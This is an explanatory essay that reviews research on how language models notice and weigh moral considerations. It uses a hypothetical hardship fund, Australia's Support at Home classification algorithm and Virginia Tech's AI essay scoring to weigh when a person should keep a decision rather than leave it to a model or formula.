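Weighing the facts of a case requires first noticing which ones matter, an ability called *moral sensitivity*. Researchers have rarely tested models for it directly. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 evaluations of models' moral abilities from 2020 to 2025. All but one asked for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer. Only one gave models raw information and required them to pick out the morally relevant details. In nearly all the others, the case writer had already left out the irrelevant ones.

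Kilov and colleagues (2025) compared the two conditions. In their first experiment, six models and a group of laypeople answered questions about 12 published moral stories. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion, and named any missing information. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers without being told who wrote them, and chose the better one on each task. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any task, and GPT-4o did better on four of the five.

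The second experiment used 12 new stories that contained irrelevant details and no morally loaded words such as "steal". Professional philosophers also took part. This time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model were significantly worse than laypeople at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.3 and the philosophers did about as well as laypeople.

The differences were modest. The researchers estimated a coefficient β for each system, with laypeople at zero, so that the chance of a rater preferring the system's answer to the laypeople's was

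1 / (1 + e^(−β))

β was −0.35 for Claude, a chance of about 41%, and 0.33 for GPT-4o in the first experiment, a chance of about 58%. The human answers had an advantage in both experiments because the researchers picked the best of several for each story but used each model's first answer. But raters may have preferred some answers for their style. Each experiment had 12 stories, so the reversal is suggestive but not strong evidence about models in general.

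It is still relevant to the hardship fund, because a flat statement resembles the second set of stories. The applicant writes that the children's shoes stood by the door and that the bank card was in the partner's coat, without using words like "abuse" or "terrified", so a reader has to notice that these details matter.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether an irrelevant emotional passage would change a model's moral verdict. They put short stories about things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before moral questions, then measured the probability each model gave to each possible answer. The models were GPT-4.1 and three small models with three or four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

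In dilemmas with no clearly right answer, the passages shifted these probabilities by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Even where the right answer was obvious, as in a choice between helping and ignoring a hit-and-run victim, unpleasant passages lowered the smallest model's probability of choosing the better action by about 30 points. On 500 everyday situations from the collection behind Delphi, they made Google's small Gemma model 48 points more likely to call an action wrong. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help.

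GPT-4.1 consistently shifted less than the small models, so the largest figures are probably weak evidence about current systems. A shift in probability also may not change the answer. A model whose probability of choosing to help the victim falls from 95% to 70% will still usually help. But if a model scores applicants from 1 to 12, a smaller shift could be enough to lower an applicant's score from 7 to 6.

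The most recent of the three studies found models much steadier. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 generate thousands of short moral cases and kept 1,000. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case, then did so again after the researchers added one of Shaw and colleagues' emotional passages, some irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history.

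The researchers compared the lists by turning each feature into a series of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how closely the series matched, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. The models' lists for the clean and noisy versions of the same case averaged 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, while lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.57 to 0.69. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what most of them were about. A much weaker model scored far lower, with several results near the level of unrelated cases, so the measure can detect at least gross failures.

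These results don't contradict Shaw and colleagues', because the studies measured different things on different models:

| Study | Models | Noise | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kilov and colleagues (2025) | Six, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Irrelevant details, no morally loaded words | Which answer people preferred |
| Shaw and colleagues | Three small models and GPT-4.1 | Emotional passages | Probability of each verdict |
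| Kilov and colleagues (2026) | Eight, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Emotional passages, irrelevant details, unrelated chats | Similarity between lists of features |

A single model could produce both patterns. After reading about a foul smell, it might name the same features of a case as before, but give one of them more weight and so reach a different verdict. The newer models may also simply be better. To find out, someone would have to run both tests on the same models.

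Stability doesn't guarantee correctness, as Kilov and colleagues (2026) acknowledge. A model that answered every case with "harm, fairness and honesty" would be perfectly stable but identify nothing specific to the case. A model could also omit the same crucial fact every time. The measure averages over features, so it can hide the loss of an important one. Suppose a model lists ten features of the applicant's statement. After noise is added, nine of them still match at 0.86, but the tenth, the joint account, is gone and its nearest match is 0.60. The average is then (9 × 0.86 + 0.60) / 10 = 0.834, which looks excellent despite the missing feature.

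Lazar, who worked on both of Kilov's studies, writes that moral sensitivity in written cases "basically seems solved", but adds that the test may be too weak to reveal the remaining failures. He also notes that anyone who has described a real situation in under 500 words has already picked out most of what matters. At the hardship fund, the applicant makes that selection with little idea of what the fund will consider important.

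### Listing considerations and using them

A model must also use the considerations it notices. *MOREBENCH* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, tests this with 1,000 moral dilemmas. Experts listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and even the best models covered only about 60% to 75% of the weighted points.

Zhu and Lazar objected that the experts had listed everything that might matter, while the models had written ordinary analyses, which nobody expects to be exhaustive. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists too, three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the experts' points. Points that only the models listed outnumbered points that only the experts listed by more than two to one. The criteria in 44% of the experts' lists were also too specific to meet the benchmark's own standard, and fixing this raised the models' original scores by an average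 of 18.4 points.

This is good evidence that the models know which considerations are relevant, though small models did almost as well. The lists from Mistral 7B, an old, small model, captured 85.7% of the experts' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists did. But its written analyses scored only 54.1%, against Gemini's 71.9%. Listing considerations is evidently easier than writing an analysis, and a long list is more likely to include the experts' points. Zhu and Lazar agree that combining considerations into a sound answer is a separate ability.

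The fund's model might therefore list joint accounts when staff ask what matters in domestic violence cases, but ignore a joint account when it scores a statement.

### The same events from another point of view

Scores should not depend on who tells the story if the facts are the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. An AI system rewrote each post in several ways, and four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged every version.

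Small edits, such as changing the weather or cutting a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is no more than expected by chance, since the models gave a different verdict on 4% to 13% of posts when rerun on the same text. Retelling the events from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, and third-person versions had the largest effect, at 27.3%. The retellings also dropped the forum's slang, so part of the effect may come from the change of genre. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the original conflict.

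Support workers often write applications for people who can't, and they naturally write "she left" rather than "I left". If the fund's model behaves like these four models, some applicants' scores will depend on whether they or a support worker wrote the application.

Applicants can also harm their case by defending themselves. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the posts, adding such a sentence made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator. An applicant whom several agencies have disbelieved may well insist that they did nothing wrong.

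How the researchers asked for a verdict mattered as much as how the story was told. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. When the models received only the post, with no instructions to judge anyone, more than half of the verdicts changed, and the share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9%. This comparison is rougher because another model had to convert free-form advice into verdicts. Even models that reason at length before answering changed 19.4% of their verdicts across the tests.

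These were difficult cases that people might also disagree about, and the verdicts changed most often where a model had at first blamed nobody or everybody. But an applicant near the fund's cut-off is also a difficult case, and the fund's choice of prompt could decide the outcome before moral considerations play any part.

### Exaggerated human tendencies

Models sometimes exaggerate the human moral judgements they reproduce. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing over acting, when following a rule conflicted with achieving better consequences.

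A second study, with 490 people, found the omission bias again. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a tendency the human participants didn't have. These models' advice could therefore depend on whether the question was about doing something or not doing it, even when the choice was the same.

People disagree about whether the first tendency is a mistake. Many people, including many philosophers, think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and they would call the preference a principle. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more broadly that such tendencies are often useful, and that choosing which ones to remove from a model is itself an ethical decision. The habit of answering "no" is much harder to defend. A model that answers "no" to both "Should the fund pay this applicant?" and "Should the fund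 turn this applicant down?" has given no usable advice. A fund that asks only the first question will never discover this, and will refuse more people than it should.

### Whether human intuitions are any steadier

Human intuitions apparently sometimes respond to things that don't matter, which makes all these failures count for less than they otherwise would. Shaw and colleagues review psychological experiments in which shoppers were more helpful near pleasant smells such as baking, people were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, and people who smelled something disgusting expressed less support for gay marriage.

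This evidence is weaker than it looks. The first two experiments measured whether people helped, and someone in a noisy street may know they ought to stop and still hurry on. Critics have also questioned the validity of such experiments. A 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that disgust had only a small average effect on moral judgements, which disappeared after they corrected for unpublished results.

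People are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when the death seems impersonal than when they would have to push someone off a bridge with their own hands. *A moral Turing test* reports that two older GPT-3.5 models showed the same pattern. Some philosophers think that pushing someone really is worse, so the difference may not be a mistake. But Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that people's verdicts on such dilemmas also depended on which one they had read first, which is hard to defend. Professional philosophers were affected about as much as everyone else.

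The fund's caseworker reads statements one after another. Just after reading about a stillbirth, they may find a flatly worded statement less serious than they would have first thing in the morning, and refusing the application may seem perfectly fair. If the fund's model scores each application separately, the previous file at least can't affect the score.

A caseworker who feels that a refusal is wrong can still use that intuition by asking what would have to change for the refusal to stop seeming wrong. If it would stop seeming wrong had the savings been in the applicant's own name, the caseworker has found a fact that the rubric handles badly, and can check it, record it and look for it in other files. If changing the facts in the file would make no difference, the caseworker has less reason to trust the intuition and good reason to reread the statement the next morning.

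## Reasons for and against leaving the decision to a human

Several arguments for leaving decisions to a human don't depend on empathy or moral intuition. A caseworker might read feelings no better than a model does, and have intuitions that vary with the
previous file, but still be the right person to decide whether the hardship fund pays. Some of the arguments are about accuracy, on which psychologists have seventy years of evidence. Others are about what an organisation owes the people it decides about, and better accuracy wouldn't resolve those. Australia recently stopped letting its assessors make decisions about home-care funding, which provides a real case to test the arguments against.

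### Broken legs

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema one evening. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare. At the hardship fund, an applicant might write in their statement that their violent partner works in the council housing office, where the applicant would have to register as homeless. No rubric lists that fact, but it changes what "a safe place to sleep" means for them.

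Meehl generally favoured formulas and worried that people would too often think they had found an exception that justified overriding one. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that when clinicians were free to depart from a statistical conclusion, their departures were wrong more often than right.

Some arithmetic explains why this happens so easily. Suppose a model scores 1,000 files and gets a share *e* of them wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *s* of the wrong scores but spoils a share *f* of the right ones. The number of correct scores then changes by

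1,000 × [*e* × *s* − (1 − *e*) × *f*]

Suppose a model gives 1,000 scores and 10% of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the mistakes corrects 60 scores. If the reviewer also changes 5% of the right scores to wrong ones, that adds 45 errors, for a net gain of 15 correct scores. At 10%, it adds 90 errors, and the fund would have done better without the reviewer. To improve on a model that is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong score as a right one. If the model is right 95% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely.

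This counts all mistakes equally, which a hardship fund shouldn't do. If the reviewer sees only refusals, one in ten of them is wrong, and the fund considers refusing someone in danger three times as bad as paying someone who could have managed, then a ratio of three is enough. The fund can also improve the ratio by restricting the grounds for an override. A broken leg and the partner's job at the housing office are both easy to check and have obvious effects. "Seems more vulnerable than the score suggests" is hard to check and has no obvious effect, and a reviewer could write it on almost any file.

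### Formulas against experts

The broken-leg argument matters more because experts don't usually beat formulas. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those from a formula or other fixed procedure. The fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal.

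The experts' experience made little difference to this pattern. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview, which gives some reason to doubt that meeting the applicant will help. This result fits poorly with Eyal and colleagues' finding that talking to someone made people better at predicting that person's opinions. The two findings could both hold if a conversation helps when it reveals the particular fact the decision depends on, but hurts when the interviewer gives too much weight to a general impression.

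Prediction software has improved enormously in the more than 25 years since these studies, so their age is hardly a reason to favour the experts. A better objection is that the studies needed an outcome to check predictions against, such as a later diagnosis. The fund could check a prediction that an applicant will be homeless within a month, but no later outcome would show whether one applicant deserved a grant more than another. The meta-analysis therefore gives no reason to prefer either the formula or the caseworker for judging who is more deserving.

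### Judging a case on its own merits

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns defends human decisions on the grounds of *individual justice*, the principle that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. A statistical system generalises by design, because it treats all applicants with the same recorded features alike, however many features its developers record. Binns concludes that only human judgement can serve individual justice.

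The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that people can't avoid generalising. A caseworker who believes an applicant because the dates in the statement match the police report relies on a generalisation about accounts with matching dates. Even an eyewitness is useful only because eyewitnesses are right fairly often. If Schauer is correct, a caseworker and a model differ in how many generalisations they use and where they got them, and the caseworker's may well be cruder.

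Part of the argument from individual justice survives this objection. A caseworker can consider a fact that a form didn't ask about, even if they then draw on generalisations to decide what it means. But a language model also reads the whole statement, including anything the form left out, so this argument counts more against fixed-rule systems than against newer ones. Binns himself accepts that individual justice can conflict with treating people consistently, and suggests dividing the work between people and machines to reduce the conflict.

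### Equity and mercy

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that even a wise legislator's general laws are bound to go wrong in some cases, because some subjects don't allow a general statement that is always correct. *Equity* means correcting the law in those cases by deciding as the legislator would have done if present. Aristotle compares it to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

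Equity means applying a rule according to its purpose. If the fund pays an applicant who can't safely touch their joint account, it still serves the purpose of its savings rule. Mercy goes further and means excusing someone from what even a good rule requires. Suppose an applicant sent in the form two days late because they had been too ashamed to write it. The deadline has a purpose and the applicant missed it, but a caseworker may still decide to accept the form.

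Human caseworkers may treat similar applicants differently. Of two people who apply two days late, one may reach a stricter caseworker or explain the delay less movingly. Rigid rules have often protected people from officials who disliked them, and an official who can bend a rule in an applicant's favour can usually also bend it against them. A fund could let caseworkers raise scores but never lower them. With a fixed budget, though, each raised score takes money from another applicant, who will never know that a caseworker made an exception for someone else.

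A fund can also turn its exceptions into rules, as it could for joint accounts. This is fairer than relying on each caseworker to notice them, but it works only if someone was able to notice and report the first case. Mercy is harder to turn into a rule, because promising to forgive any deadline missed out of shame effectively changes the deadline.

### Someone who could be in the applicant's place

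Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), defend human judgement on grounds meant to hold even if machines made fewer mistakes. They expect the argument that humans are more accurate to weaken as technology improves. They rely instead on *role-reversibility*, which they argue democracy requires: the people who make decisions should themselves be liable to have such decisions made about them. A juror judges knowing that they could one day be a defendant, while a machine will never stand trial.

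The argument is stronger than the argument from lived experience because it doesn't require the decision-maker to feel anything for the person they are assessing, or to have been through the same events. But many human decisions fail the test too. An asylum officer with secure citizenship is very unlikely to need asylum from the country they work for. A well-paid trustee of a hardship fund may be nearly as unlikely to end up in its applicants' position.

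Rules can also be role-reversible without a person applying them. Ministers and civil servants who write a formula for rationing elderly care can expect to grow old under it, and a rule that applies to the people who wrote it has some claim to democratic equality. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would presumably answer that this isn't enough, because nobody who could be in the applicant's place has to look at the case and decide it. Their argument depends on whether having such a person decide matters morally, apart from its effect on the result.

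### A hearing, reasons, and someone to answer for the result

Many people want to be heard before an organisation decides about them, and not only because it might get them a better result. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set students a work target. Some students gave their opinion beforehand, others could speak only after the target was final, and a third group had no say. The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

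That result should make organisations uneasy as well as sympathetic. If a pointless hearing makes people feel fairly treated, a fund can satisfy applicants at little expense by having someone listen and then sending a decision it had already made. A genuine hearing has to be able to change the decision, but the listener doesn't also have to be the one who decides. A support worker could take down the applicant's account and correct the file, and software could then score the corrected version.

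One argument for leaving the decision to a human is that a human can give the applicant a reason. The applicant can then check it and point out a mistake, such as counting savings that belong to somebody else. But Haidt's work on moral judgement suggests that people may find their reasons after they have decided. A simple rule-based system can do better, because it can list exactly which answers produced the result. A language model may not, because its written explanation may have little to do with how it arrived at the score.

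Finally, people want somebody to answer for a decision. Unlike software, a caseworker can feel shame or be dismissed over a refusal they signed, and can be asked to defend it. But where an organisation accepts responsibility for its software, as a hospital does for its scanners, the organisation can answer for the decision and pay compensation that no caseworker could afford. Putting a named person at the end of the process can even make things worse if that person takes the blame for a result they had no real power over.

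### The case against a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and getting reasons, the need for individual and properly reasoned decisions, and harmful side effects for other people. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right.

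Huq favors a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would cover due process, privacy and equality. This position is persuasive when machine decisions are compared with the human decisions people usually get. An official who rejects forty claims a day doesn't give each one a proper hearing. Nor can anyone inspect the official's reasoning, or rerun the decision with one fact changed to see whether the answer would differ.

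In statistics, a score is *calibrated* if the predicted chances match what happens. Among applicants to whom a model gives a 30% chance of homelessness, about 30% should become homeless. This narrow standard is easy to meet. If one applicant in five becomes homeless, a model that gives every applicant a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Huq clearly means something more demanding, but his proposal still works best where there is an outcome to measure. It gives less guidance to a fund that has to decide whose need matters most. It also does little to address Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument about the juror and the defendant, since they never claimed that the juror was better calibrated.

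### Noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collect evidence of how much human decisions vary when they should be the same. They call this variation *noise*. At an insurance company, they had underwriters set premiums for identical cases. The median difference between two underwriters was 55%, whereas executives tend to expect about 10% on such a task.

The best-known figures from a sensitive setting come from *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag's study of US asylum decisions. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. In one regional asylum office, some officers approved no Chinese applicants while others approved up to 68%. Across the immigration courts, female judges granted asylum in about 54% of cases and male judges in about 37%.

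Differences between the cases can't plausibly explain a gap of 83 percentage points between two judges in the same Miami building who were both hearing Colombian applicants. Which judge heard the case mattered more than anything the applicant was likely to say. Yet these applicants had nearly everything that defenders of human decisions ask for: a person listened to them, could consider unexpected facts, and put his or her name to the decision.

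Noise and bias both add to error, in a way that a standard formula makes exact. For a set of judgements about the same case,

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is how far the average judgement is from the truth and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements around that average. Take an older person who needs A$30,000 of help a year. Suppose that assessors get this right on average, but with a standard deviation of A$8,000. Their mean squared error is 8,000², or 64 million. A formula that always awards A$24,000 has no noise and a bias of A$6,000, so its error is 36 million. By this measure the formula is much better.

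The formula also leaves everyone in that position A$6,000 short. For 1,000 such people, the assessors would award roughly the right total but distribute it unevenly, while the formula would save the government A$6 million, so a treasury might prefer it for reasons unrelated to fairness. Squared error also treats A$6,000 too little and A$6,000 too much as equally bad, but too little is worse for someone who can't wash without help.

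Organisations can reduce noise without removing people. Averaging the independent judgements of four assessors halves the noise, because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of assessors. Kahneman and his co-authors also recommend scoring separate parts of a case before forming an overall view. But four assessors cost about four times as much as one, and a government with a long waiting list may prefer an algorithm.

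### How Australia classifies people for home care

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for help that lets older people stay in their own homes. An assessor, in person or by telephone, enters the person's information into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* reports that an algorithm then uses written rules to assign one of eight levels of ongoing support. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told the outlet that it was "not aware of AI being used" in the assessments. The IAT is therefore a test case for taking the decision away from people, separate from any doubts about language models.

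Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three layers in the algorithm. It starts with what the person can do, then accounts for how well their current help meets their needs, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex. The published rules contain the first two layers but, according to an official's email, leave out the regression equations used in the third. An older person therefore couldn't have worked out their own level from the published rules.

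The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the system, says in a submission to the Senate, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), that the order of the layers matters. Someone with dementia may be physically able to shower but unsafe doing it alone. The Inspector-General argues that the algorithm can treat this person as independent and steer them towards a low level before it considers their cognition.

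A separate algorithm decides how soon the help arrives, by adding up points:

| Circumstance | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Needs urgent access to home support | 2 |
| Lives in a remote or small rural area and has waited over six months | 1 |

A case needs five points to be classed as "urgent". Someone with dementia who lives alone and needs urgent access gets four, so the system classes them as "high" priority. At the end of 2025, 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue were classed as urgent, or about one in a thousand. In June 2026 the government changed the rules to give all five points to anyone with motor neurone disease, which can progress very quickly. The change builds in an exception for everyone with that diagnosis, but people with other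 fast-moving illnesses have to wait for another amendment.

### Why the override went

Officials told a Senate hearing that the government decided in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget to remove the override, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The change took effect with the new programme. An assessor can still depart from the algorithm to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but can't move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing support. In its papers, the department justifies this on legal grounds, saying the rules prescribe the criteria for each level and allow no other result.

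They also give a reason of principle, that people with similar characteristics and needs should get the same funding. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the minister, Sam Rae, also says the previous system misallocated A$4 billion. If that is right, the argument is serious, because money that goes to someone who doesn't need it isn't available for a person on the waiting list. And two neighbours with the same needs shouldn't get different help because different assessors visited.

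But the algorithm guarantees the same result only for the same answers, and people still supply those. Assessors may score the same person differently, and many have told the Inspector-General that older people understate their difficulties, which is harder to spot by telephone. The tool draws on 11 clinical instruments, each with its own error, and Aged Care Insite points out that these errors compound. An assessor who thinks a result is wrong and can't change it also has a motive to adjust the answers until the level looks right. If assessors do this, the inconsistency shifts into the answers, where nobody measures it.

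The evidence behind the tool is thinner than the department's figure of 22,000 assessments suggests. The assessments came from a pilot that began in April 2023 to collect data for the classification system. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data for the department and found that assessors barely used the cognition tests in the first half of the pilot. This may bear on the complaints about dementia, though the review doesn't establish a connection. Taylor Fry did not examine whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker, because that was outside the review's scope.

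### Complaints, reviews and the Ombudsman

Older people can ask the department to review their level within 28 days. About 800 had done so by late March 2026, according to Healthed. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Excluding those last two groups, reviewers changed or set aside 59% of decisions.

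That isn't the tool's error rate, because the people who ask for a review are those who think their level is wrong, and some frail people with a wrong result never ask. If reviewers have to follow the same rules as assessors, they can presumably change a level only by correcting the answers that went in, so the changes may not even be evidence against the algorithm. Still, the figures are evidence that a second look often matters.

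Politicians reacted before anyone had better evidence. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that on 2 July 2026 the Senate passed an opposition bill to restore the override, with the governing Labor Party voting against it, and that Rae promised a mechanism of his own. The Inspector-General describes Rae's mechanism as a way for assessment organisations to refer cases to the head of the department, and thinks it falls well short of an override. The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Aged care service delivery* had earlier urged the Inspector-General to consider an urgent review of the whole assessment system.

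In *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, used one man's visa case to argue that agencies must be willing to check automated decisions. The Ombudsman's report on the IAT came out on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes, it found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, hadn't adequately explained how answers become results, and hadn't complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman couldn't yet say whether outside experts could reproduce results from it.

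The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. But the investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct, or how often they were wrong. The Australian case therefore shows what people object to losing, but not that assessors would score older people better than the algorithm does.

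Much of what critics object to losing could be kept without letting assessors override the algorithm. The government could publish the equations, tell each person which answers led to their level, and correct wrong answers quickly. Other objections would remain. At the Senate hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could neither override the result nor have their written observations count. An assessor who has watched someone try to make tea and listened to their concerns must still pass on a level the assessor thinks is unsafe. *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, published in The Medical Republic, reports that the department attributes wrong results to assessors, which makes it hard to tell who is accountable for the decision.

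The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. This is a limited form of what Aristotle called equity. Its value will depend on who decides what counts as exceptional and how long older people wait for that decision. A narrow route limits noise, but it can't help much if the algorithm is wrong about something as common as dementia.

An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027, and it could collect evidence that has been missing from the debate. Several assessors could independently classify the same few hundred people without seeing the algorithm's result. The differences between their classifications would measure the noise in human judgment, and a follow-up some months later could show which classifications, including the algorithm's, had come closest to the help each person turned out to need. Taylor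 Fry gave similar advice at the start, saying it would be prudent to run such a system for a while before using it to determine anyone's funding.

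## Forms of human involvement and the legal tests for it

Organisations use the phrase "human review" for arrangements that differ in who scores first, what the reviewer sees, which cases reach them and what they may change. Australia's aged-care assessors, for example, take part in every case but can't override the result. These differences determine which mistakes a reviewer can catch and whether the reviewer counts as human involvement under the law.

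### Six designs

The hardship fund could involve a person in at least six ways:

| Design | Who scores first | What the reviewer sees | Which cases | What the reviewer may change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every score | Model | File and score | All | The score, before it takes effect |
| Independent double scoring | Model and reviewer, separately | File only | All | Their own score; another person settles large gaps |
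| Referral of uncertain cases | Model | File, usually with the score | Those the model is unsure about | The score, before it takes effect |
| Random audit | Model | File and score, usually afterwards | A random sample | Mainly how the system scores later cases |
| Monitoring | Model | Totals and trends | None individually | The system's settings, or whether it runs |
| Review on appeal | Model | File, score and the applicant's objection | Those that applicants contest | The score, after it has taken effect |

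A caseworker who approves every score can correct any mistake visible in the file, such as the model counting the partner's savings as the applicant's. But no one judges the statement before seeing the model's score. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn that people who see a score first tend to notice the information that fits it.

A random audit can catch mistakes that the model didn't flag and the applicant didn't suspect, because the sample doesn't depend on either of them. It usually finds common errors but often misses rare ones, and it does nothing for applicants outside the sample.

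Monitoring can reveal a sudden change, such as a fall in scores for statements by support workers after the fund rewords its prompt, but it misses errors that cancel out. If the model scores 20 applicants two points too high and another 20 two points too low, the average stays the same. Monitoring also misses an error that was present from the first day, because no trend changes.

An appeal can bring in facts that only the applicant knows, such as why they can't use a joint account. But the applicant has to know that something went wrong and have the energy to say so, and someone whom four agencies have already disbelieved may not have that energy. Appeals also don't correct scores that are too generous, because nobody appeals against those.

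### Virginia Tech's second reader

Applicants to Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, write four short essays, which are scored on a 12-point scale. Two people used to score each essay, and a third stepped in when their scores differed by more than four points. Since the 2025–26 admissions round, one person and one AI model have scored each essay, and a second person steps in when the scores differ by more than two points. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* describe the model as a way to "confirm, not replace" the human reader's score. Admissions staff still make the final decisions.

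The university made the change because it had too much to read. Virginia Tech reports that it received a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, 10.2% more than the year before. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reports that these students were competing for about 7,000 places and that, even with 200 readers, the university was sending out decisions later and later. A human reader averages two minutes per essay, while the model can scan about 250,000 essays in under an hour. The university estimates that the model saves at least 8,000 hours.

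That is roughly the time that one full set of human readings would take:

57,622 applicants × 4 essays × 2 minutes ≈ 7,700 hours

The university therefore gets the whole saving only if it calls in second readers about as rarely as it used to call in third readers. If the gap is narrower, it may need second readers more often.

The new rule is stricter about a mistake that only one scorer makes. Suppose an essay deserves a 9 and a tired reader gives it a 6. If the model gives it a 9, the gap is large enough to bring in someone else under the new rule, whereas the same gap between two readers wasn't large enough under the old one. A careful reader can also expose a clearly wrong score from the model. This assumes that the reader settles on a score before seeing the model's.

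### When both scorers make the same mistake

A disagreement rule can't detect a mistake that both scorers share, because the mistake disappears when one score is subtracted from the other:

reader's score = right score + shared error + reader's own error

model's score = right score + shared error + model's own error

difference = reader's own error − model's own error

Suppose an essay deserves a 9, but the reader and the model both take four points off for plain writing. The reader is also a point generous that day, so the reader gives it a 6 and the model gives it a 5. Nobody else reads the essay, because the scores are within the permitted gap of two points. Narrowing that gap to one point wouldn't help, since the scores differ by only one.

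The university couldn't detect the problem from how often the two scorers disagree either. If each scorer's own errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, then, ignoring rounding, the two scores will differ by more than two points on about 16% of essays and by more than four on about 0.5%. These percentages are the same whether the shared error is zero or four points. On these invented figures, the two-point rule would send about 36,000 essays to a second person, which would take about 1,200 hours and correct any of the shared error only by luck.

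Only evidence could show whether Virginia Tech's readers and model make the same mistakes, but if the model learned from past readers' scores, it will have picked up the habits those readers shared. The university says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but comparing its scores with human scores wouldn't reveal those habits.

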